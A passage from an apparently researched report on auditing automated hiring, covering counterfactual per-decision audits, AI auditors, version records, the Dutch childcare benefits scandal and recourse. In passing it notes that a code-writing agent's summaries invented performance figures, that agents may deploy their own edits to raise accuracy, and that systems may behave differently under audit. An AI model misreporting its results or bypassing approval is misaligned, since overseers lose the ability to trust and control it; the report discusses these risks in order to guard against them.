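| The generator's instructions and search history | Whether anyone asked for the deduction, and which other functions the agent tried |

Local Law 144 audits need only access to records of past decisions. The auditor depends on whoever supplies those records, so she should choose the period herself and check that no applications are missing. If she is allowed to run new cases through the system, she can do paired tests without seeing the code, which suits a vendor that wants to protect a trade secret. A system may perform differently under audit than in use.

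The search history is the most unusual evidence on the list, because people who write a rule by hand rarely keep a record of the rules they rejected. Suppose the agent tried 60 functions, and the winner matched supervisors' past ratings 81.0% of the time. The best function without the deduction matched them 80.8% of the time and had an impact ratio of 1.00. The auditor can then show that the firm could have avoided the whole disparity by accepting 0.2 percentage points less accuracy. With only the final code, she would have to build the alternative herself to prove it existed.

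The agent's instructions help auditors assign responsibility. If the head of recruitment told the agent to "prefer people in steady work", the deduction for employment gaps follows from her request. If the instructions never mention gaps, the agent may have learned the pattern from the supervisors' ratings, and any other function built from those ratings could repeat it.

The log has to come from the software that ran the functions, because the agent's own summary can contain invented performance figures, as AIDE's reports did. Full access also exposes applicants' personal data and the firm's methods. A confidentiality agreement can protect both, as long as it leaves the auditor free to publish her conclusions.

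### Auditing each decision

An impact ratio of 0.76 gives the firm no indication of whose rejection to reconsider. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes to answer that by running every application through the system twice. The auditor divides the facts about applicants into legitimate qualifications and protected attributes with their proxies. She scores each applicant as she is, then sets the protected facts to the values of the favoured group and scores her again. If s is the scoring system, x the applicant's real data and x′ the altered data, the shift is

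Δ = s(x) − s(x′).

The audit flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. The rejected applicant for Job 1 scored 48 with a gap of 14 months. If the auditor treats the gap as a proxy and sets it to two months, the applicant scores 60 and would advance. Compared with a two-month gap, the 14-month gap shifts her score by −12 points, and her name goes on the list for review.

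Barach tested the method on two public datasets, using models trained for the purpose. One holds US census records, and the test counted people with an income above $50,000 as advanced. The other, COMPAS, concerns predictions of reoffending. In the census test, altering sex, race and age changed 8.0% of 14,653 decisions. Only about 130 people, or 0.9% of the total, were rejected but would have been advanced after the change.

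The remaining 7.1% must be people whom the model advanced but would have rejected after the change, and they make up more than half of everyone it advanced. This is puzzling, because giving people the attributes of the favoured group should rarely lower their scores. Barach reports that reversing every flagged decision would raise women's impact ratio from 0.078 to 0.449. The reported figures imply that the share of women advanced would rise from about 1.4% to 3.6%, while the share of men advanced would fall from about 18% to 8%. A large part of the improvement in the ratio would therefore come from rejecting men who had advanced.

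The paper also reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would uncover 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% if reviewers prioritised members of disadvantaged groups. It gives the shifts an AUC of 0.963 for identifying changed decisions, against 0.672 for group membership. But Barach defines a biased decision as one that the two queries would change, so the method partly determines the labels used to evaluate it. An auditor with both scores doesn't need a ranking, since she can list the 130 rejections that would change.

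On COMPAS, nearly all the flagged decisions were harmful, and correcting them raised the impact ratio from 0.645 to 0.703. Correction did not bring the ratio up to 0.8 in either dataset. Barach explains that supposedly legitimate facts, such as education and hours worked, still correlate with the protected attributes. This limitation matters in hiring, where the method would miss the deduction in Job 1 unless the auditor had listed employment gaps as a proxy.

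Barach didn't test a live hiring tool and doesn't expect the same numbers from one. But running two queries per application takes very little compute and produces a list of people whose cases someone can reopen. This would be a useful addition to a bias audit but a poor substitute for one, because a proxy nobody suspects can produce a low impact ratio without a single flagged decision.

### Using AI as the auditor

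Reading all 1,520 rejections in the two-job example would take a person about 250 hours at ten minutes each. A language model could read them in an afternoon and repeat the work whenever the function changed. It could also search thousands of lines of agent-written code for proxies and run paired tests on combinations of attributes that no human team would have time to cover.

An auditing model may make the same mistakes as the system it audits. Suppose a screening model wrongly rejects 100 people, and an auditing model whose errors are unrelated would catch 80 of those mistakes. If both models have a flaw that causes 50 of the wrongful rejections, the auditing model misses all 50 and, at the same 80% success rate, catches only 40 of the rest, though its report would look just as thorough. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to make similar errors even when different companies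 develop them, so choosing an auditing model from another developer helps only partly.

AI seems better suited to audit work that a person can check. If a model reports that group B's rate is 38%, anyone can recalculate it, and if it reports that the program misread a date, anyone can open the résumé. But the two models may make the same mistake when judging whether a rejection was reasonable. The auditor should therefore have people read a random sample, and should also give the model some rejections already known to be mistaken and count how many it misses. A person or firm should sign the report, because a model can't be held responsible for a careless audit.

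### What an audit gives the people it concerns

An applicant who reads that her group's impact ratio was 0.76 has learned something, but the figure alone gives her no way to reopen her case. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, offer a way to judge such measures by what an affected person can do with them. They ask four questions, which fit New York's law as follows:

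| Question | Under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|
| Who is affected? | Candidates, grouped by race and sex |
| What harm is tracked? | Lower selection or scoring rates |
| Where can a person complain? | The city department, whose handling of complaints the Comptroller criticised |
| Who has authority to correct it? | Nobody under this law, which leaves remedies to other mechanisms |

A measure that addresses only the first two questions makes a system visible but doesn't let people challenge it. Gaikwad and colleagues also distinguish an organisation's duties from rights that a person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for responsible use, for example, directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right, so a resident who never receives a notice can't use the framework to demand one.

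One study drew on interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council and 49 policy documents from 19 states. In North Carolina, duties to record the state's own AI systems were already in force, but procedures for challenging and correcting AI decisions were still advisory. The state has set dates and assigned officials for the missing parts, so the gap may close. Federal policy, however, has dropped some protections. A 2024 memorandum required agencies to offer notice, opt-outs, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 removed notice and opt-outs but kept appeal, human oversight and the inventories of AI systems.

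The evidence comes mainly from one state's government, and the researchers assessed what the rules allow, not how many people obtained a correction. Employers may behave differently, but the distinction also applies to bias audits. Under California's registry law, the auditor gives its report to the client. A member of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which gives the public power over the auditor but doesn't reverse a rejection.

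Audits can still help applicants indirectly. Published rates may give a lawyer grounds to investigate, and a regulator can see a pattern that no single applicant could prove. These benefits depend on someone else deciding to act. An employer could give applicants more by promising in its notice to find the cause of any statistically significant impact ratio below 0.8 and correct every affected decision within a set time. The notice should also name an outside body that applicants can ask to enforce that promise.

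## Controlling and recording changes to the procedure

An audit covers only the version of a procedure that the auditor examined. New York's law requires an audit within the past year, but a vendor could change its tool the day after the auditor finishes. To stay accountable, a deployer has to know when the procedure changes, decide which changes to allow, and be able to show which version produced each decision.

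### How a procedure changes

| Kind of revision | What happens | How the deployer could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | Someone refits the model to newer cases, perhaps every quarter | A vendor retrains without telling its customers |
| Continuous learning | The system adjusts its weights whenever new outcomes arrive | Each change is small, and there is no release to announce |
| An agent rewriting the code | The agent edits the program, often to raise its accuracy score | The agent has permission to put its own changes into service |
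| An update to the AI model the procedure calls | The model's developer alters it but keeps the same name | Nothing in the deployer's own files changes |

Updates to an outside AI model are the easiest changes to miss. Cho and Koshiyama found that post-training determined whether a model was too optimistic or too pessimistic, so an update that includes more post-training could change who clears a fixed cut-off.

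Some developers let customers choose a dated version of a model, which stays the same until the developer retires it. An employer can also check for changes by running the same 200 stored applications through its system every morning. If an update changes 2% of decisions, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 200 results will change (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). With a language model, whose output can vary between runs, the employer has to compare averages over several runs, as in a paired test.

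### A revision that the bias audit misses

Suppose the firm retrains its function for Job 1 and runs the same 1,500 applications through both versions:

| | Version 2 selects | Version 2 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 selects | 570 | 120 | 690 |
| Version 1 rejects | 120 | 690 | 810 |
| Total | 690 | 810 | 1,500 |

Version 2 still selects 690 people. In group A, 80 people lose their place and 80 others gain one, and in group B, 40 lose and 40 gain. The selection rates therefore stay at 50% and 38%, and the impact ratio at 0.76. A bias audit of version 2 would report the same figures as before, although 240 of the 1,500 applicants (16%) get a different decision.

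Two people with identical records could apply in March and June and get opposite results because the firm replaced version 1 of its model with a retrained version 2 in between. The difference may be justified, since version 2 may have corrected some of version 1's mistakes, and retraining would be pointless if it never changed an answer. But the firm should be able to explain why the results differed.

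The firm can start by checking how much of the change comes from new evidence. The analyst retrains version 1 several times on random resamples of its original data. If those copies disagree with version 1 about 14% of applicants, most of the 16% change would probably have occurred without new evidence. The firm could then choose, from several equally accurate candidates for version 2, the one that changes the fewest answers. That would spare applicants some arbitrary reversals, but it would also preserve more of version 1's errors, so someone should read a sample of the changed cases before choosing.

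### Learning only from the people it selected

Retraining is supposed to correct mistakes, but a hiring system can learn little from its wrongful rejections because the firm finds out how well someone does the job only if it hires them.

Suppose 100 applicants a year have been out of work for more than a year. The function estimates that 40% of them would do the job well, which is below the 50% cut-off, so it rejects them all. In fact, 65% would do well. Because the firm hires none of them, next year's data contain no new evidence about them, and the estimate stays at 40%. The function also estimates that 60% of people who took a certain training course would do well, when only 45% would. The firm hires some of them and sees the results, so the next retraining lowers the estimate. Retraining can therefore correct the estimate only for groups the firm hires from.

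Other employers might hire the applicants with long gaps and find that they do well. But if those employers use the same vendor's screen, that evidence may not exist anywhere.

One remedy is to hire some rejected applicants at random. If the firm hires 20 of the 100, about 13 should do well. If the 40% estimate were right, 13 or more would do well only about 2% of the time, so the firm has reason to doubt the estimate. When the analyst retrains the function, she counts each of the 20 five times, because each represents five of the 100 applicants.

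This experiment leaves the firm with fewer good employees and takes 20 jobs from people with higher scores. Suppose 70% of the people the function normally selects do well, so the 20 jobs would otherwise have produced 14 good employees. If the estimate was wrong, the firm gets about 13 and learns that it has been missing 65 suitable candidates a year. If the estimate was right, it gets only eight. Interviewing the 20 without hiring them would avoid these losses, but the firm would learn only what its interviewers think of them.

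A lender that approves applicants at random loses money on some of the loans, and borrowers who default are harmed too. A benefits agency that uses a model to choose which claims to check lacks evidence about the claims it never checks. It can get that evidence by checking some of them at random, but then people it has no reason to suspect must go through a review.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

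The Dutch tax authorities used a model of this kind. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how they falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of childcare benefit fraud. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised wrongly accused parents at least €30,000 each.

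Amnesty International focuses on the risk classification model, which it calls a self-learning algorithm that could change how it worked "independently and autonomously". Two letters to parliament from the Dutch finance ministry are more detailed. The ministry was defending its own conduct but also admitted serious failings.

According to the first letter, from the Ministerie van Financiën (2021) on 26 November, the authorities used the model from April 2013 to November 2019. Every month, before paying rent and childcare benefits, they gave each draft award a risk score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and over 90% of awards scored below 0.2. Staff then reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for, without knowing the scores or why the model had picked those cases. Between 2014 and 2019 they reviewed about 79,000 people the model had selected.

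Several parts of this process came from people:

| Part of the process | What determined it |
|---|---|
| Which facts the model could use | Benefits staff and data specialists, mostly in 2013 |
| How much each fact counted, and at what value | The model, which relearned this from new examples |
| Which examples counted as incorrect | Officials who reviewed the applications |
| How many applications to check | The number of staff available |
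| What a mistake cost the parent | The benefits law and officials' strict application of it |

Staff included a yes-or-no indicator for Dutch nationality. The ministry's stated reasons were a benefit fraud case involving Bulgarians and staff experience that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. The model then learned from past cases how much a "no" should raise the risk.

The model was also trained on its own selections: its first examples were mainly applications that staff had already reviewed, but later ones included applications it had chosen itself. A further letter from the Ministerie van Financiën (2021), dated 8 December, adds that the model learned from officials' decisions about people on a fraud watch list, whose applications all went to manual review. If officials treated those people more harshly, the model could learn to treat similar people as risky. The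 authorities added some randomly chosen applications, but the letters don't say how many.

The model also gave less weight to the nationality indicator, which officials had assumed was relevant, as it learned from more correct applications by people without Dutch nationality. Staff removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018, more than five years after they had introduced it. A deputy ombudsman had questioned it in 2013.

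In one month of 2019, after the indicator was removed, people without Dutch nationality were still overrepresented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores, as were single parents and families with incomes below €20,000. The ministry attributed part of this to demographics, since people on low incomes receive the largest benefits, but said it couldn't rule out bias. Most of the people the model selected would probably have stayed in the highest-risk group even if one fact about them had been different. A paired test on nationality alone could therefore have missed much of the problem.

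Officials, rather than the model, decided whether someone with a high score was entitled to the benefit. Amnesty International says selection immediately suspended payments. But the ministry's letter, published a month later, says new applicants waited for their money, sometimes for months, while existing recipients kept their current benefit and waited only for any increase they had requested. Until October 2019, officials could stop and reclaim the whole benefit because a document was missing or the parent hadn't paid a small part of her own contribution. Separate group investigations of parents who used suspected childcare providers didn't use the model.

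The model influenced who faced a review, and officials' strictness made that review ruinous, so it would be wrong to blame the scandal on an algorithm that taught itself to discriminate. The model and the strictness probably reinforced each other, because an official who rejected a whole application over a small error also gave the model another example of an incorrect application.

The authorities controlled changes to the model poorly. Staff evaluated its technical performance and financial yield, but the ministry admitted that they had not thought enough about its purpose or overall results. The authorities formally adopted its data protection assessment in March 2021, eight months after shutting the model down for good. When parliament asked how heavily each indicator had counted over the years, the ministry replied that the weights could differ from month to month and that each indicator's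 effect depended on the others, so it couldn't isolate any single indicator's effect. It released more than 70 documents but couldn't guarantee that the set was complete, because staff hadn't stored most of them in a central archive.

In its *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority urgently asked the tax administration for a plan to test its automated selection tools. The authority's *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) confirms that the plan arrived by the 1 December 2025 deadline.

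### When advice to a rejected person expires

A rejected applicant may spend months following advice that no longer works when he reapplies. Suppose an applicant for Job 1 has five years' experience, 25 points on the skills test and no employment gap. Version 1 gives six points for each year of experience, so his total is 30 + 25 = 55, and he needs 60. The firm tells him that five more points on the test would be enough. He takes a course and scores 30, but version 2 gives only five points for each year of experience. His total is 25 + 30 = 55, so he fails again.

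*Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) uses the term "unfortunate counterfactual events" for cases like this, in which a model update invalidates advice before the person can benefit from it. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proves that when the data change, there is always some chance that an update will invalidate the advice. It also finds a trade-off between making advice easy to follow and making it unlikely to fail.

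One response is to ask more of the applicant. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduces ROAR, a method for finding advice that is likely to still work after the model changes. The firm might tell our applicant to gain ten points instead of five. That would double what he has to do, but he would also pass under version 2.

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, tested ROAR and two similar methods on 39 datasets. In each run they trained a model, assumed that everyone it rejected followed the advice, and then replaced the model using data from a second group of people. In most datasets, the settings that made advice last longer also made the burden more unequal between groups. They explain that long-lasting advice directs people towards combinations of facts that are common among successful cases, which usually reflect how the majority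 lives. In hiring, such advice might favour a formal degree over self-taught skills. Some settings kept increasing the disparity even after the advice was as reliable as it could be.

Ganesh and colleagues propose that the deployer share the burden by training several models of similar quality at each update and choosing the one that keeps the most past advice valid. The chosen model has to serve everybody. Suppose 20 people have followed their advice, and each has an independent 90% chance of acceptance under any given model. A single model would accept all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). With ten models to choose from, the chance that at least one would accept them all rises to 73%. In the experiments, choosing from ten models helped, and choosing from 100 helped more, especially where about half the advice would otherwise have failed. But even the best model sometimes left some people's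 advice invalid.

It may be simpler for the firm to put an expiry date on its advice, say 12 months, and assess anyone who follows the advice in that time with the version that produced it. Our applicant would then advance under version 1. This suits a small promise such as an interview. But a lender would be right to refuse a loan if new evidence showed that the borrower couldn't repay it, although it should explain this and not just say that its model had changed. Neither approach helps when the person applies to another organisation.

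### Keeping a version record

To use version 1 a year later, the firm needs more than a file called "version 1". For each version, it should store:

- the code or fitted weights, the cut-off, and the training data and labels
- the instructions to the generator and the log of its search
- the name, dated version and settings of any outside AI model
- the test results, the name of the person who approved it, and the dates it was in use.

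For each decision, the firm should store the version number, the facts the system used, the score, and anything a recruiter changed. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a similar chain of records for AI agents, which they call "decision–action lineage". It covers the source data, each inference and recommendation, and the final action and its effects, and it records each handoff between agents. These handoff records would help a firm that uses one agent to read résumés and another to score them.

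The firm can test its records by picking ten old decisions at random and trying to reproduce them. It may not be able to reproduce them exactly if the system called an outside model that its developer has since retired. The firm should save the model's full responses and run any paired tests an appeal might need while the model is still available.

Keeping applicants' data for years creates a privacy risk. A reasonable compromise is to restrict access to the stored applications and delete them once the time for appeals and legal claims has passed.

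### Proving which version was in use

A dishonest firm could show an auditor one function and use another, or rewrite its records after a complaint. A cryptographic commitment makes this detectable. The firm combines the function's file, v, with a long random string, r, and runs them through a hash function, H, which turns any file into a short fingerprint:

c = H(v, r).

The firm gives c to the auditor before using the function. Changing even one character of the file would produce a different fingerprint, and finding another file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. In a dispute, the firm reveals v and r, and the auditor recalculates c. The random string stops outsiders from working out a simple points table by trying likely versions until one matches.

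This shows that the firm has kept the file, but not that the firm used it to reject a particular applicant. Joshua Kroll and colleagues address that problem in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) by combining commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The firm could commit to its function and to the applicant's data, then prove that the committed function gave her 48 points. She could check the proof without seeing the function. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) describes a related scheme that can record commitments on a public blockchain so nobody can back-date them.

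Kroll and colleagues argue that such tools can do more for fairness than demanding transparency. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes often lie in wider social processes, not the code. She seems right about discrimination. Proving that the firm applied its deduction for employment gaps consistently wouldn't justify the deduction, and a proof based on a misread date would confirm the wrong score. But an audit is worthless if the firm doesn't use the function the auditor examined, and commitments solve this separate problem.

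For most employers, depositing a fingerprint of every version with an outside auditor would be enough to start with, and it costs almost nothing. An employer that relies on an outside AI model can't fingerprint weights it never receives, so the model's developer would have to deposit that fingerprint.

### Limits, new tests and rollback

The firm should decide in advance which changes need approval:

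| Change | What must happen before use |
|---|---|
| Faster code that gives the same results on every stored application | An automatic comparison and an entry in the record |
| Retraining with the same facts, labels and cut-off | The full tests before use, and the analyst's signature |
| A new fact, label, cut-off or outside AI model | The same tests, and approval by the reviewer of the rule |
| A new purpose, such as using the driver screen for promotions | The same process as for a new system |

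Software permissions should enforce these limits. An agent can propose a new version in a separate copy of the code, but only a person should be able to put it into service. The firm should also compare each proposal with the last version a person approved, not just with the one before it. Otherwise, an agent that changes 1% of answers each week would stay within a 2% limit every time, yet up to half the answers could be different after a year.

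Some events should prompt new tests even if nobody has proposed a change. The numbers here are suggestions:

- any unexplained change in the 200 stored applications
- a selection rate that moves by more than five percentage points for any group
- three successful appeals with the same cause
- a new application form, or a new program for reading résumés
- six months since the last full test.

If a new version fails, the firm needs a quick way to return to the old one. Staff should practise switching back, because the old version can stop working when the database changes or an outside model is retired. If the old version no longer works, recruiters should read applications themselves until the firm has a sound replacement.

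Rollback protects only future applicants. Suppose version 2 handled the 1,500 applications before the firm discovered that it misread some dates. The analyst reruns the applications with version 1 and finds the 120 people whom version 2 rejected and version 1 would have selected. The firm should offer them interviews, as it would after a successful appeal, without withdrawing interviews from the 120 people whom only version 2 selected. If version 1 also misreads dates, the analyst has to correct it before rerunning the applications.

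### Rules for planned changes

A regulator can approve changes to a medical device in advance. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that a manufacturer describe its planned changes, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what their effects will be. The FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission. According to Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a manufacturer without such a plan needs separate authorisation for each significant change.

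The EU AI Act similarly requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is either a change to the system's intended purpose or a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance don't count as substantial. A deployer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties.

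| | FDA plan | EU AI Act, for hiring systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the planned changes | The FDA | Usually the provider itself |
| What a planned change requires | The tests set out in the plan | The measures in the provider's own documentation |
| What an unplanned change requires | A new authorisation if the change is significant | A new assessment if the modification is substantial |

The most important difference is who reviews the plan. A hiring vendor could define its planned changes so broadly that almost no change counts as substantial, and no outsider would have to approve the plan beforehand. An employer can partly make up for this with a contract that requires the vendor to show the plan to an independent auditor and announce every new version.

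The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short for many disputes. The age-discrimination collective action against Workday covers applications made since September 2020, and an applicant may take more than six months to learn that she has a claim. The Act addresses the feedback problem directly by requiring providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. For hiring systems, these duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027.
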